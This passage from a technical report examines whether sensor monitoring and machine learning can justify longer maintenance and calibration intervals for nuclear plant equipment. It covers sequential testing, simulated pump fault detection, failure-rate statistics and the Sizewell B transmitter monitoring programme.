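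Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but also lets more real faults through, which lowers the coverage. A better approach is to accumulate evidence over several readings. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a way to do this in the 1940s, called the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two explanations, one in which the average residual is zero and another in which a fault has shifted it by an amount M. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, each new residual r adds this to a running score:

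(M/σ²) × (r − M/2)

Residuals near zero push the score down, and residuals near M push it up. The user chooses α, the acceptable chance of a false alarm, and β, the acceptable chance of missing the shift. These set two thresholds:

upper threshold = ln((1 − β)/α)

lower threshold = ln(β/(1 − α))

If the score rises above the upper threshold, the software raises an alarm. If the score drops below the lower one, the software classifies the signal as healthy and resets the score to zero. If the score is between the two, the software waits for another reading.

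With α at 1 in 10,000, β at 1 in 100 and a shift as large as the noise (M = σ), the thresholds are 9.2 and −4.6. The test needs about 18 readings on average to detect the shift, or 18 minutes at one reading a minute. A fixed threshold with a 1 in 10,000 false-alarm rate would take about five hours, because a shift that small seldom pushes a single reading over it. The test also raises fewer false alarms, because the 1 in 10,000 chance applies to each decision instead of each reading, and it takes about nine readings to clear a healthy signal. The 1,000 signals would produce about 16 false alarms a day instead of 144.

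The calculation assumes that the error in each reading is independent of the last, which is rarely true in a plant. If an unusually warm river pushes a residual up for an hour, the test counts the same error 60 times and may raise a false alarm. Engineers can take readings less often or model the correlation, but both slow detection.

Feedback from engineers can also help. Idaho National Laboratory found that a model detected more true anomalies after receiving some labeled examples, and suggested that this would help plants work through a backlog of possible anomalies.

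### The NRC's recirculation pump experiment

NRC staff have built and tested a detector for early signs of failure in a boiling water reactor's recirculation pumps, which push water through the core (Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues, 2025, *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*). All their data came from a simulator normally used to train operators.

They ran the simulated plant at full power for about four hours and recorded 46 quantities every second, 14,878 times in all. Using expert judgment and plots of how the plant responded to faults, they selected seven of these as inputs: the reactor's power and, for each of two pumps, the flow and the pressures at the upper and lower seals. They trained an autoencoder to reproduce windows of these readings, trying lengths of 10, 15 and 20 seconds.

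The team trained a second network, the classifier, to identify six malfunctions, three in each of the two pumps: upper seal failure, lower seal failure, and runaway, in which the pump speeds up out of control. They simulated 500 one-minute runs of each malfunction, with severities from 0.1 to 50 percent. They used 80 percent of the 3,000 runs for training and split the rest between tuning and testing. The classifier reached 99.92 percent accuracy. It had no category for a healthy pump and assigned a malfunction to any input, so it could work only after the detector had found something wrong.

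The team then tested the two networks together on 27 simulated hours of operation. In 26 of them, a single fault began after 10 to 30 minutes. In the other, a seal fault came and went at increasing severity. The team first set the alarm threshold at the largest reconstruction error in the training data, but random variation in normal operation could still exceed it, so they doubled the threshold. The detector then found the fault in all 27 cases, and the classifier identified each one correctly. Detection took 7.4 seconds on average and 42.5 seconds at the 95th percentile.

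Next, the team simulated a leaking heat exchanger tube, a malfunction that had not been part of the original design. The detector could not tell the leak from normal operation. The team also trained a new classifier with the leak as a seventh category. It performed worse than the original, and adding the leak interfered with its learning of the other six malfunctions. Villarreal and colleagues concluded that the seven inputs did not capture the effects of the leak. Without that information, neither a different threshold nor a larger network could have fixed the problem.

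For a plant that wants to change an interval, the failed test is more informative than the 27 successes. The successes show that the detector can find six malfunctions its designers had in mind when they chose the inputs, but coverage also depends on failures that nobody simulated. Before changing the interval, an engineer would need an assessment like EPRI's, which checks whether sensors can detect each way a pump can fail.

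The simulated faults also reached their full size at once, and Villarreal and colleagues say it is uncertain how the classifier would respond to slower ones. Maintenance mostly deals with slow wear, which may take months to become visible. A detector that uses 20 seconds of data can't detect a trend over months, only the difference between current readings and the training data. In the tests, smaller faults produced smaller errors, so a slowly growing fault would stay below the doubled threshold for some time. It could still be detected, and a plant has far more than 7.4 seconds to find a worn seal, but the experiment does not measure how early a detector would find one.

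The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. Even with no false alarms in four hours, the true rate could be as high as 18 a day, at 95 percent confidence. Simulated readings are also cleaner than real ones, and the team trained the detector only on readings from full-power operation. Villarreal and colleagues acknowledge both of these limits and recommend trials with real plant data.

### Results from real plants

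Idaho National Laboratory has applied its Automated Latent Anomaly Recognition Method (ALARM) to data from an operating plant. The software cleans the data, sorts the sensors into overlapping groups whose readings tend to move together, and models each group using PCA or the leave-one-out method. Farber and Agarwal report that it formed more than 1,000 groups covering over 1,500 sensors. The models for four groups detected a condenser problem, although nobody had specified the type of fault or its location. Their scores rose as the problem developed and should fall once maintenance fixes it. In *ALARM*, a description for potential buyers, Farber and Al Rashdan add that the software can use anomalies confirmed by engineers to improve its accuracy.

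Automatic grouping lets plants monitor systems that engineers would not have time to model by hand. But Farber and Agarwal do not give a false-alarm rate, the number a plant would most need with 1,000 groups. The condenser example also does not show how many other problems the software missed.

Models can also go out of date. In *Robust Fault Detection with One-Class Training*, Ifeanyi and Coble used data from the circulating water pumps, which are not safety-related, at the Hope Creek plant in New Jersey. They tried to detect clogging of one pump's intake screen from hourly readings of 69 signals. The early 2014 records contained 7 samples with the fault and 23 without it, and the early 2018 records contained 4 and 18. Ifeanyi and Coble trained each model only on healthy samples and set the threshold so that about 2 percent of healthy validation samples would exceed it.

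PCA and an autoencoder both did very well when the training and test samples came from the same year. When the researchers trained them on 2014 data and tested them on 2018 data, after operating conditions had changed, the autoencoder missed faulty samples and PCA did worse still. A third model learned to place healthy samples close together and measured how far a new sample lay from their center, instead of reconstructing the readings as the other two did. It classified the 2018 samples perfectly, but only after the researchers had adjusted its threshold. Plant operators would have to choose the threshold before they knew which samples were faulty. Even a perfect score on four faults is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 47 percent.

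Each faulty sample ran from five days before the maintenance to five days after it. The models therefore had data from after the repair, so the study shows that they could recognize a clogged screen in hindsight, but not how many days' warning they would have given.

Retraining a model on recent data would help it keep up with changing conditions, but it also makes slow wear harder to detect. If staff retrain the model every three months and a bearing runs slightly hotter each time, the model learns each increase as normal and never raises an alarm. A plant can reduce this risk by keeping an unchanged model from just after the last overhaul and comparing each retrained model with it.

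Chatzidakis, Theos and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Nuclear Cybersecurity States Using Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning*, found a similar drop at a research reactor at Purdue University. They trained three classifiers to recognize cyberattacks and other abnormal events from the reactor's signals. On data from the original experiment, all three had F1 scores between 99.7 and 100 percent. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of events that the classifier catches. On new events, one classifier stayed at 100 percent, one fell to 86 percent, and one fell to 34 percent, with 5,981 false positives. The events were attacks, not worn parts, but classifiers used for maintenance can also have near-perfect test scores and then do much worse on new events.

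Much of the published research uses test data that does not represent wear. *Neuromorphic Continual Learning for Sequential Deployment of Nuclear Plant Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a standard benchmark of labeled attacks for anomaly detection in industrial control systems. It also cites a neural network that detected cyberattacks on a simulated plant before the reactor's protection system acted. An attacker changes a signal deliberately, often within seconds, so high scores on such data are weak evidence that a method can detect a bearing wearing out over two years.

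At the May 2026 meeting, Curtiss-Wright, which sells a monitoring service, described a power plant where the oil in a bearing had become about 20 °F hotter than normal. The control system showed an oil pump as running, but the pump had tripped shortly after starting without raising an alarm. Staff started the other pump and the temperature dropped. The residual had revealed a fault that the ordinary instruments showed as normal operation. Curtiss-Wright also listed difficulties with the service, including poor communication, too little time and a lack of follow-up. Better algorithms would not solve these problems, and alarms do not add to coverage unless someone follows them up.

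### Equipment that seldom runs

Nearly all of these results come from machines that run continuously, which emergency pumps and diesel generators do not. Yun, Jiang and colleagues say in *Subspace-Driven Learning for Anomaly Detection in Process Transients* that current methods should work very well at stable full power, where plants have extensive data. Godbole and colleagues, in their study for the NRC, use the reactor coolant pump as their detailed example, and it runs whenever the plant does.

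Plants currently turn off their fault-detection software when the power level changes, to avoid false alarms, and so miss any faults that appear then, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Plant Modernization* list of reports. A standby pump's test consists largely of similar changes, because the pump starts, runs briefly and stops. Data from startups can help identify faults if the model allows for the changing conditions. Metroscope described a plant that had lost 6 megawatts of output after a startup. A steady-state model detected the loss and attributed it to a leaking drain, but could not identify which one. A model of the startup itself identified three drain valves that had stayed open, and operators recovered the lost output.

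Data is very scarce. A pump that runs for an hour every quarter produces four hours of running data a year, about as much as Villarreal and colleagues used to train their detector. At one reading a second, that is 14,400 readings, but they come from only four runs. Readings within a run share the same water temperature, valve settings and sensor placement, so averaging them doesn't remove the differences between runs.

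The sequential test needed about 18 independent readings to detect a shift as large as the noise. Collecting them takes 18 minutes for a machine that supplies one every minute, four and a half years for a pump that supplies one per quarterly test, and 27 years for a pump tested every 18 months. *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025), a review for the Swedish regulator, lists the quality and quantity of training data among the main obstacles to machine learning in the industry. Standby equipment is an extreme case of this problem because it supplies so few readings.

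Plant operators also want monitoring so that they can test less often, but if the tests are the main source of data, fewer tests mean poorer monitoring. If the sensors pick up nothing useful while the pump is idle, coverage between tests is close to zero however good the model is. Physical equations don't help, because an idle pump has no flow in or out, so its mass residual is zero whether the pump works or not.

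Sensors can detect some faults in idle equipment, such as low oil, a loss of control power, a valve in the wrong position or falling pressure in the air tanks that start a diesel generator. Simple alarms already cover many of these. This monitoring helps catch faults between tests, but it reveals little about a worn bearing or a seized shaft.

For mechanical faults, the best prospect is to get more information from each equipment test. The number of readings that the sequential test requires is inversely proportional to the square of the shift relative to the noise. If a fault shifted a measurement by three times the noise, two or three equipment tests would be enough instead of 18. Detailed recordings, often called signatures, can provide such measurements.

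A motor's current changes with the load on its shaft. In an induction motor with broken rotor bars, extra peaks appear in the current on either side of the supply frequency. Their distance from it depends on how much slower the rotor turns than the magnetic field. With a 60-hertz supply and a rotor turning 1 percent slower than the field, the peaks are at 58.8 and 61.2 hertz. Technicians can measure the current at the electrical switchgear, which is often far from the pump and outside radioactive areas.

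Vibration is better for detecting bearing damage. Each time a ball rolls over a pit in the outer ring, it causes a small shock. The shocks repeat at roughly 0.4 times the number of balls times the shaft's speed, or about 108 a second for nine balls and 30 turns a second. A rise in vibration at that frequency points to the bearing even if the overall vibration has hardly changed. The sensor has to take at least 216 readings a second to capture it, and in practice many more. The plant computer at Salem stores only one value a minute, which is far too slow.

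The traditional test of a valve measures how long it takes to open or close. Recording motor current or stem force throughout the stroke shows more. Tight packing around the stem raises friction along the whole stroke, while damage at one point causes a brief peak. Either could appear long before the total time exceeds its limit. At 1,000 readings a second, a ten-second stroke yields 10,000 values instead of one, but they all describe the same stroke.

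Signatures help only if a test takes place after a fault becomes visible and before it causes a failure. Suppose bearing damage shows in the vibration for 12 months before the bearing fails. Quarterly tests would record it about four times, enough to confirm a trend and begin to estimate the remaining useful life. Tests every 18 months would have a one in three chance of missing those 12 months entirely, and the bearing would then fail without warning. If the damage showed for only six months, the chance would be two in three.

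## Turning an alarm into a maintenance date

An alarm alerts engineers to a change in a machine, but they can't set a repair date from the alarm alone. They also need to know which part is failing, how fast it is getting worse, and how long it will take to obtain parts and reach the machine.

In Curtiss-Wright's example, the bearing oil got hot because an oil pump had tripped, and staff fixed the problem by starting another pump. A worn bearing could cause the same rise in temperature, and it might last for months or only days. If a worn bearing usually fails six months after the first alarm and a replacement takes nine months to arrive, the plant can't plan the repair unless it keeps a spare.

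At the NRC's May 2026 meeting, Metroscope said that engineers currently judge an alert's severity from experience, and staff schedule the work when the calendar allows. Idaho National Laboratory presented a more formal method that compares possible maintenance dates using the likely time to failure and the costs of repair and lost output. That method works for a feedwater pump, but an emergency pump produces no output to lose, so its schedule would need another measure of harm, such as the core damage frequency.

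An alarm on an emergency pump may also leave no time to plan maintenance. The pump has to run for as long as an accident requires, so its remaining life has to be counted in running hours. If a bearing has 200 hours left and the accident analysis assumes 30 days (720 hours) of operation, the pump is already unfit, even if it starts at every test.

### The latest acceptable date

Remaining useful life is the estimated time until a degrading component can no longer do its job. Engineers can estimate it by extending a trend. Suppose a pump's vibration has risen from 2 to 4 millimeters per second in ten months, and the limit is 7. If it keeps rising by the same amount each month, the pump has 15 months left. If it keeps doubling every ten months, the pump has about eight. Both curves fit the two measurements, so engineers have to know how this kind of damage usually grows.

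The estimate of a pump's remaining life is the middle of a range, so a plant that schedules the repair for the estimated end of life accepts roughly a 50 percent chance that the pump will fail first. A safer rule is to schedule the repair for the latest date by which the chance of failure is still below a set limit. If the estimate is 15 months with a standard deviation of five months, and the errors follow a normal distribution, a 5 percent limit puts the repair just under seven months away.

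Without a trend to extend, engineers can apply the rule to the component's age. In the Weibull model, a component that has survived to age a fails before age t with probability:

1 − exp((a/scale)^shape − (t/scale)^shape)

Setting this equal to the limit p gives the latest acceptable age:

t = scale × ((a/scale)^shape − ln(1 − p))^(1/shape)

For the illustrative component, with a shape of 2.5 and a scale of 15 years, at age six and with a 5 percent limit, t is 7.07 years, so the next overhaul is due in about 13 months. A 1 percent limit would allow only three months, and a 10 percent limit about two years. The parameters matter as much as the limit. If the true scale were 12 years, the overhaul would be due in less than eight months at the 5 percent limit.

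Monitoring can allow later maintenance by reducing the chance of a failure without warning. If it catches half of all developing failures in time to act, the plant can accept about a 10 percent chance that a failure develops and still keep the chance of a failure without warning near 5 percent. The plant can then wait nearly two years before maintenance instead of 13 months.

Under this rule, staff who recalculated the date every month would keep postponing the overhaul, and each postponement would satisfy the 5 percent limit. For example, a component still working at age seven gets a new date almost 11 months away. By age eight, it would have run a 10 percent risk of failure since age six. The plant can prevent this by keeping the first date unless new evidence justifies a change, or by setting a backstop interval, a maximum time after which staff do the overhaul whatever the monitoring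 shows.

The choice of date is narrower if workers can open the pump only during refueling outages. If the next outage is 18 months away, the pump has about a 7 percent chance of failing before then. That exceeds the limit, so workers have to overhaul it during the current outage.

Repairs complicate the calculation because they rarely make the whole machine new. Spangler, Agarwal and Cole (2023), in *A Hybrid Reliability Model Using Generalized Renewal Processes for Predictive Maintenance*, criticize the common use of a single average time between failures because it ignores aging and assumes perfect repairs. Their model gives a repaired machine a "virtual age" somewhere between new and its true age. In the Weibull example, the next maintenance date after a repair at age six is 13 months away if the repair leaves the component as old as before, 26 months if it halves the component's age,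 and 55 months if it makes the component new.

Spangler and colleagues fitted their model to the history of a plant's circulating water system, which is not safety-related. The model matched the records better than a constant failure rate did. In simulations, replacing equipment less often cut the total cost of ownership by up to 10.7 percent.

### Updating a failure rate with fleet data

Test intervals depend on the failure rate, which is hard to estimate for equipment that rarely fails. Dividing failures by hours gives a rate of zero for a pump that has never failed, which can't be right. Bayesian updating avoids this by starting from an earlier estimate, called the prior, and adjusting it with new evidence.

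Analysts often describe the prior with a gamma distribution, because its two parameters act like a number of failures and a number of hours. Updating it takes only addition:

new mean rate = (prior failures + observed failures) / (prior hours + observed hours)

A prior of 0.5 failures in 500,000 hours gives a mean rate of 0.000001 per hour, the same as the illustrative pump's. If 20 similar pumps then complete five years without a failure, they add 876,000 hours, and the mean falls to 0.5/1,376,000, or about 0.00000036 per hour. Five years of data from one pump alone would have lowered it only to about 0.00000092.

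The best test interval varies inversely with the square root of the failure rate, so it grows proportionally less than the rate falls, from 2,000 hours to about 3,300, or four and a half months. The new rate is also uncertain. The true rate has a 5 percent chance of being above 0.0000014 per hour, which is higher than the original mean, and a single failure among the 20 pumps would have raised the new mean to 0.0000011. The absence of failures over 100 pump-years therefore supports a modest extension, but not a move to 18 months.

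According to the NRC's *Exploring Advanced Computational Tools and Techniques with Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2022), Idaho National Laboratory uses industry operating experience to update the component failure rates in the NRC's risk models. The statistical methods date from 2003 and 2007, so the updates don't depend on machine learning.

Pooling is valid only if the pumps are alike in the ways that affect failure, including their design, surroundings, operation and maintenance. If 19 of the pumps are in clean, dry rooms and the twentieth is exposed to salty air, the pooled rate is a poor guide to the twentieth's failure rate. The plants also have to define failure in the same way. If the prior already includes some of the fleet's records, adding them again counts the same evidence twice. Where plants differ moderately, analysts can use a hierarchical model, which jointly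 estimates the fleet's average rate and the spread between plants.

Age is easy to overlook when pooling records from different plants. If the failure rate is constant, 100 pumps running for one year count the same as one pump running for 100 years. But if every plant overhauls its pumps at six years, the pooled records contain no data on pumps that have run longer than that without an overhaul.

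### How many faults the monitoring has to catch

A plant that wants to rely on monitoring for a longer interval has to show that its coverage is high enough. If the true coverage is c, the chance of catching n faults in a row is cⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that coverage is at least c, the plant needs enough successes to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(c)

| Coverage to demonstrate | Faults needed with no misses | Faults needed with one miss |
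|---|---|---|
| 50% (doubles the interval) | 5 | 8 |
| 75% (quarterly to yearly tests) | 11 | 18 |
| 83% (quarterly to 18-month tests) | 17 | 26 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

These have to be real, separate degradations that the monitoring caught early enough for staff to act. Ten alarms about one bearing count once.

Even five faults may be hard to find, because a fleet of 100 pumps like the illustrative one would have fewer than one failure a year. If degradations are as rare as failures, collecting 17 would take about 19 years, or almost a century for a failure mode that accounts for a fifth of them.

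The plant needs this evidence for each important failure mode, because success with one is weak evidence of success with another. A model that has caught 17 worn bearings may still miss a sticking valve. A random sample of all failures would in principle be enough to show overall coverage, but test faults are seldom a random sample. A longer interval can also change the mix of failures by giving slow processes such as corrosion more time.

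Villarreal and colleagues tested their detector and classifier together on 27 simulated runs. Even if those runs had been random, independent samples of real faults, catching every one would have demonstrated only about 89 percent coverage of the six malfunctions. It would still have provided no evidence about the heat exchanger leak, whose effects the chosen measurements did not capture.

In *Technical Assessment of the Application of Digital Twin and Prognostic Tools*, written for the NRC, Chen, Godbole and colleagues (2025) make choosing the degradation mode a separate step in designing a monitoring program, before choosing what to measure. Their example for a reactor coolant pump, which they class as safety-related, covers only leakage through the thermal barrier, which protects the pump's bearings from the hot reactor water. Other degradation modes would need the same treatment.

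### How maintenance distorts the record

Good maintenance prevents the failures that a model would learn from. If workers overhaul a working pump after six years, they leave what statisticians call a censored record, which shows only that the pump would have lasted more than six years.

Ignoring censored records makes equipment look less reliable than it is. Suppose a plant has 20 pumps and overhauls each one after six years, but two fail earlier, at four and five years. The average age at failure is four and a half years, which could wrongly suggest an overhaul every four years because it leaves out the 18 pumps that ran the full six years without failing. Together, the 20 pumps ran for 117 pump-years with two failures, or one failure per 58.5 pump-years.

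Standard survival methods count each censored pump as a survivor up to its overhaul, but they can't determine when it would have failed without the overhaul. A Weibull model with a shape of 1 and one with a shape of 2.5 can both give a 10 percent chance of failure by age six. By age eight, the first gives 13 percent and the second 19 percent, and two failures are far too few to tell which model is right.

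The labels in the surviving records can be poor too. In *Nuclear Power Fault Diagnostics and Preventative Maintenance Optimization*, Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) studied condensate pumps, which return water from the condenser toward the reactor or steam generators. They used repair work orders to identify faults and assumed the equipment had been degraded before each repair. Experts then estimated from temperature readings when the degradation had begun. When the trained model flagged other periods, the team could not be sure whether the model had found new faults or learned from inaccurate labels.

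Walker and colleagues also propose extending intervals one task at a time when the repair history is clean. If a pump's only recurring problem is a leaking seal, which inspections find, the plant might do oil and vibration analysis less often. This is more careful than extending every interval at once, but a clean history could mean either that the pump needs less maintenance or that the maintenance has been preventing problems.

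Failure records become harder to interpret once a model sets the maintenance schedule. Suppose that 10 of 100 pumps would fail during their seventh year, and monitoring leads staff to overhaul eight of those ten at age six. The record then shows two failures among the remaining 92 pumps, or about 2 percent. An analyst who treated the eight early overhauls as routine would conclude that seven-year-old pumps rarely fail, and might recommend a longer interval or less monitoring. The standard methods assume that pumps are removed for reasons unrelated to their condition, but staff overhauled these eight early only because of their condition.

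Conversely, a false alarm can enter the records as a success if every alarm leads to a repair, because nobody finds out whether the pump would have failed without the repair. Agarwal and colleagues note that replacing or refurbishing a pump or motor usually changes the system's normal measurements, so the model needs a record of when that happened.

A plant can limit these errors by recording the reason for each job, what the model predicted beforehand and what workers found. It can also keep a few randomly chosen machines on the old schedule for comparison. This reduces the savings, but without the comparison it is hard to tell whether the model is working or the equipment is simply reliable.

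### Substitutes for real failures

In a seeded-fault test, engineers deliberately damage a spare pump or a test rig in a known way and check whether the monitoring detects the damage. This is the most direct way to collect 17 or 59 examples of one failure mode, and it suits standby equipment because the rig can repeat the real pump's short test runs. But a notch cut into a bearing may not behave like a crack that grew over several years, and 59 runs with the same damaged bearing are not 59 independent faults. Such tests can show that a fault is detectable at a given size, though they reveal little about how long it takes to grow.

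Simulators are cheaper and can include faults too rare or dangerous to create. *Modeling of vertical motor driven pump for simulation of a fault* (2023) describes a simulation meant to produce data for faults with little or no data in plant records. In slides on digital twins, the NRC says its own case studies were hypothetical and used synthetic data.

The thermal barrier study by Godbole and colleagues illustrates the problem with using simulated data to set a maintenance date. The researchers had no suitable experimental data, so they used a full plant simulator at three power levels and three points in the fuel cycle. They raised the leak from zero to 50 gallons per minute in a little over two hours and trained a neural network to estimate its size from 53 measurements. That estimate helps staff decide how serious a leak is, but the researchers had chosen how fast the leak grew, so the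 data could not show how long a real pump would have left.

Inspection records can help estimate a component's remaining life. At each overhaul, workers can measure the wear before they clean or replace anything. If a bearing has used 40 percent of its allowed wear after six years, that is evidence about its remaining life even though nothing failed. Argonne National Laboratory reports that plants had been overhauling feedwater pumps that were still serviceable and within specification. Each of those overhauls was a chance to measure how much margin remained, but a note with only the words "found satisfactory" doesn't record it. Engineers also have to extrapolate from good measurements with care, because wear can speed up.

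Sharing data between plants gives a model more real faults to learn from, provided that the equipment is similar enough. Getting access to the data can be a serious obstacle. *PMDT* (Goldfarb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the final report of a project led by GE Research, describes a plan to use maintenance records from the utility Constellation to build a system that recommends repairs. The team never obtained the records and used text from gas and steam power plants instead. Plants can also train a shared model by exchanging its parameters instead of their raw data, but gaps in their records would still affect the model.

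Of these substitutes, inspection records are the best source for how fast equipment wears, and seeded faults are the best for measuring fault detection. A plant would need both to justify a maintenance date, since each measures something the other does not.

### Studies that go from monitoring to a schedule

Few recent studies use sensor readings to set a maintenance date, and most that do rely on simulated equipment. Baranowski and Bauer (2026), in *Optimization of Predictive Maintenance Schedules under Uncertainty*, compared five scheduling rules on five simulated machines over 12 time periods. The work received European rail funding and used no nuclear data. Three of the rules each used one kind of information (the calendar, expected usage or estimated remaining life). The other two combined all three and chose dates using 800 simulated futures, with one minimizing the average cost and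 the other the average cost of the most expensive tenth.

| Rule | Average cost | Average maintenance period |
|---|---|---|
| Combined, lowest average cost | 149 | 2.0 |
| Combined, lowest cost in the worst tenth | 149 | 1.8 |
| Calendar only | 917 | 6.4 |
| Remaining life only | 1,132 | 8.6 |
| Usage only | 1,296 | 8.0 |

The combined rules cost about a sixth as much as the calendar rule because they scheduled maintenance much earlier. Better information therefore does not always lead to longer intervals. The comparison favors the combined rules, since their dates were chosen to minimize the same cost formula used to score every rule. A shorter calendar interval might have removed much of the cost difference.

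Scheduling by remaining life alone did worse than scheduling by calendar. That rule used a trigger probability of 60 percent, far looser than the 5 percent limit in the Weibull example, so the result reflects the choice of limit more than the value of remaining-life estimates in general.

Mahamadou Saley, Moyaux and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing failure prediction in nuclear industry*, used real data from equipment that takes samples of nuclear material. They call the equipment critical, which is not the same as safety-related. A model trained only on measurements and fault records predicted failures three hours ahead with an F1 score of 56 percent. When the researchers added knowledge from experts and maintenance documents, the warning time rose to 24 hours and the score to 93 percent. This knowledge helped them separate real faults from sensor disturbances, fill gaps in the data and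 focus on the most important failures. A day's warning lets staff repair equipment that works in repeated cycles before the next cycle starts, but it is too short to set the interval for an overhaul that needs months of planning.

*A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) goes further toward automatic scheduling, but only in a simulation of an advanced reactor cooled by molten salt. The control software balances power demand, maintenance costs and safety limits, and schedules shutdowns for pump maintenance. It includes a program trained by reinforcement learning, a method of improving decisions by trial and error. The software relies on equations for pump wear that the researchers supplied, so those equations limit how accurate its maintenance dates can be.

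The clearest remaining-life estimate for safety equipment concerns small electronic parts. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Statistical Models and AI for Predictive Maintenance*, studied photo-couplers in reactor protection systems, which pass signals by light between electrically separate circuits. They aged samples at high temperature and compared a neural network with conventional statistical models. Both predicted lifetimes of 22 to 24 years. The agreement is reassuring, but it also means the network added little to the estimate. Both methods used the same test data, so errors in that data could affect both predictions. If heat had sped up aging 20 percent less than the researchers assumed, a 22-year prediction would be more than four years too long.

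The GE project came closest to scheduling work on a safety system. Goldfarb and colleagues studied a generic high-pressure injection system, which supplies emergency cooling water and has more than 130 maintenance activities. They compared its baseline schedule with one that used equipment condition to find work that could be combined or deferred. They report significant labor savings but give no figure, and they did not consider the effects on outage length or staffing. The team's fault models, which were developed for other components, easily met their target for detecting faults, but keeping false alarms low enough was harder in realistic conditions. To justify a new interval for such a system, a plant would have to show how the new schedule affects the system's unavailability, not just that it saves labor.

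## Where monitoring has already replaced fixed intervals

Some plants already use monitoring to decide when to recalibrate pressure transmitters, the instruments that send readings of pressure, water level or flow to the reactor's protection system. Plants traditionally recalibrate every transmitter at each refueling outage. Since 2005, engineers at Sizewell B in England have compared the transmitters' readings with each other while the reactor runs, so technicians have been able to skip many of the calibrations. Several US plants now have permission to do the same. The method uses averages instead of machine learning.

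### Comparing transmitters with each other

A plant has several transmitters for each important quantity, so that one failure can't disable the protection system. Their readings should agree, and a transmitter whose reading moves away from the others has probably drifted.

Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), a company in Tennessee, applied this idea at Sizewell B. Hashemian (2006), in *Plant Application of On-Line Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension of Safety-Related Instruments*, describes the project in a report that AMS prepared for EPRI and the plant's operator, British Energy. The software gives each transmitter a weight equal to the number of others that agree with it to within a set band. It then calculates:

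estimate = sum of (weight × reading) / sum of weights

In Hashemian's example, three transmitters read 76.6, 76.3 and 76.1 bar, and the band is 0.2 bar. The last two agree, so each has a weight of 1. The first agrees with neither, so its weight is 0. The estimate is therefore 76.2 bar, and the first transmitter appears 0.4 bar too high. A simple average would have included the outlier, raising the estimate to 76.33 bar and making the first transmitter appear only 0.27 bar too high. The weights therefore reduce the smearing that affects kernel regression.

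The method needs at least three transmitters, because a disagreement between two doesn't show which one is wrong. In Nuclear Engineering International's *The Sizewell B experience*, EPRI's Rick Rusaw puts the minimum at "probably three, ideally four". Extra transmitters also make the average more accurate. If their errors are independent, the average of four has half the typical error of one.

If two of three transmitters drift together, the software flags the healthy one as the outlier. Under Sizewell B's maintenance plan, technicians therefore calibrate the whole group when any transmitter in it exceeds its limit.

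Readings at full power cover only one part of a transmitter's range. An instrument could be accurate at normal pressure and wrong at the pressure where the protection system has to act. Engineers therefore also use data from startups and shutdowns, when many readings cover a wide range. This doesn't work for every transmitter. Containment pressure, for example, hardly changes except during a leak test, which Sizewell B performs every five years. In a document in the NRC's files, AMS accepts that plants may not be able to use its method for transmitters that normally operate near the bottom of their range.

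### The change at Sizewell B

In 2001, British Energy reviewed its calibration records and found that almost all of Sizewell B's transmitters stayed accurate for much longer than one 18-month fuel cycle. Hashemian reports that the company used this history to justify a maximum interval of eight years, and added monitoring for extra confidence.

The plant has four safety channels, each with its own transmitters. British Energy planned to skip calibration in one channel in 2005, two in 2006 and three from 2008. Technicians would then calibrate one channel at each outage, in rotation, along with any transmitters that had drifted. They would calibrate each transmitter at least every fourth outage, or every eight years if every fuel cycle lasts the two years assumed in the plant's safety case. Calibrating one channel at every outage should reveal any drift shared by all four within one cycle.

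The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, approved the change on three conditions. The plant had to develop its own expertise instead of relying on a contractor, human analysts had to take part in the decisions, and staff had to inspect the transmitters and their piping regularly. Technicians could notice leaks or damage during calibration visits, so fewer visits would otherwise have meant fewer inspections.

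In the first cycle, monitoring showed that about 80 percent of the candidate transmitters had stayed within their limits. Technicians skipped calibration for most of these, or 70 percent of the candidates, and calibrated the other 10 percent as a precaution.

Most of the expected savings came from shorter outages. Calibrating all the transmitters inside the containment building took about 25 days, and British Energy wanted 20-day outages. AMS estimated the change would save about $5 million per cycle, at $1 million for each day avoided. This is a vendor's forecast, and a plant whose outage length depends on other work would save far less. Of the 77 primary protection transmitters in containment, 64 suited the method. Calibrating a quarter of those at each outage would avoid 48 calibrations and save only $144,000, at AMS's figure of $3,000 each.

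The safety benefit may matter more. Technicians' errors during an outage affected about 5 percent of Sizewell B's transmitters, and the plant had to recalibrate those within a couple of months. Typically, fewer than about 5 percent drifted out of calibration in a fuel cycle. Calibrating every transmitter may therefore have introduced about as many errors as it corrected. Technicians could also miscalibrate all four channels in the same way if they used faulty test equipment. The four readings would then agree, and the error might go unnoticed for some time.

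In the plant's risk model, the core damage frequency rises from 2.09 to 3.78 in 100,000 per year if the protection system's chance of failing when needed rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Hashemian mistakenly describes this 81 percent increase as less than 2 percent. A longer calibration interval should have a much smaller effect. Hashemian's pessimistic case is a fourfold increase in the risk from unreliable transmitters. If the whole protection system became four times as likely to fail, a straight line between the model's results gives an increase of about 2.5 percent in the core damage frequency.

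### How much drift the comparison catches

Sizewell B used both methods at the same time for several cycles, so analysts could compare the monitoring with a manual calibration of the same transmitter. The NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which assesses the AMS method, gives the results:

| Result | Share of calibrations |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and manual calibration agreed | 81.8% |
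| Monitoring flagged a transmitter that needed no adjustment | 17.7% |
| Manual calibration found a problem that monitoring had missed | 0.5% |

Coverage is the share of drifted transmitters that the monitoring caught. Most of the transmitters had not drifted, so the 0.5 percent figure does not mean that coverage was 99.5 percent. If 5 percent had drifted, coverage was 90 percent, and if 2 percent had drifted, it was 75 percent. By the formula for hidden faults, calibrating a transmitter at every fourth outage instead of every outage requires 75 percent coverage, so Sizewell B met the condition if at least 2 percent of its transmitters had drifted.

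The monitoring also raised a false alarm for more than one transmitter in six. That rate would be unworkable in a system that monitors 1,000 signals every minute, but here a false alarm only leads to a calibration that the old schedule would have required anyway. Engineers can therefore set tight limits, accepting more false alarms to get higher coverage.

### What the NRC required

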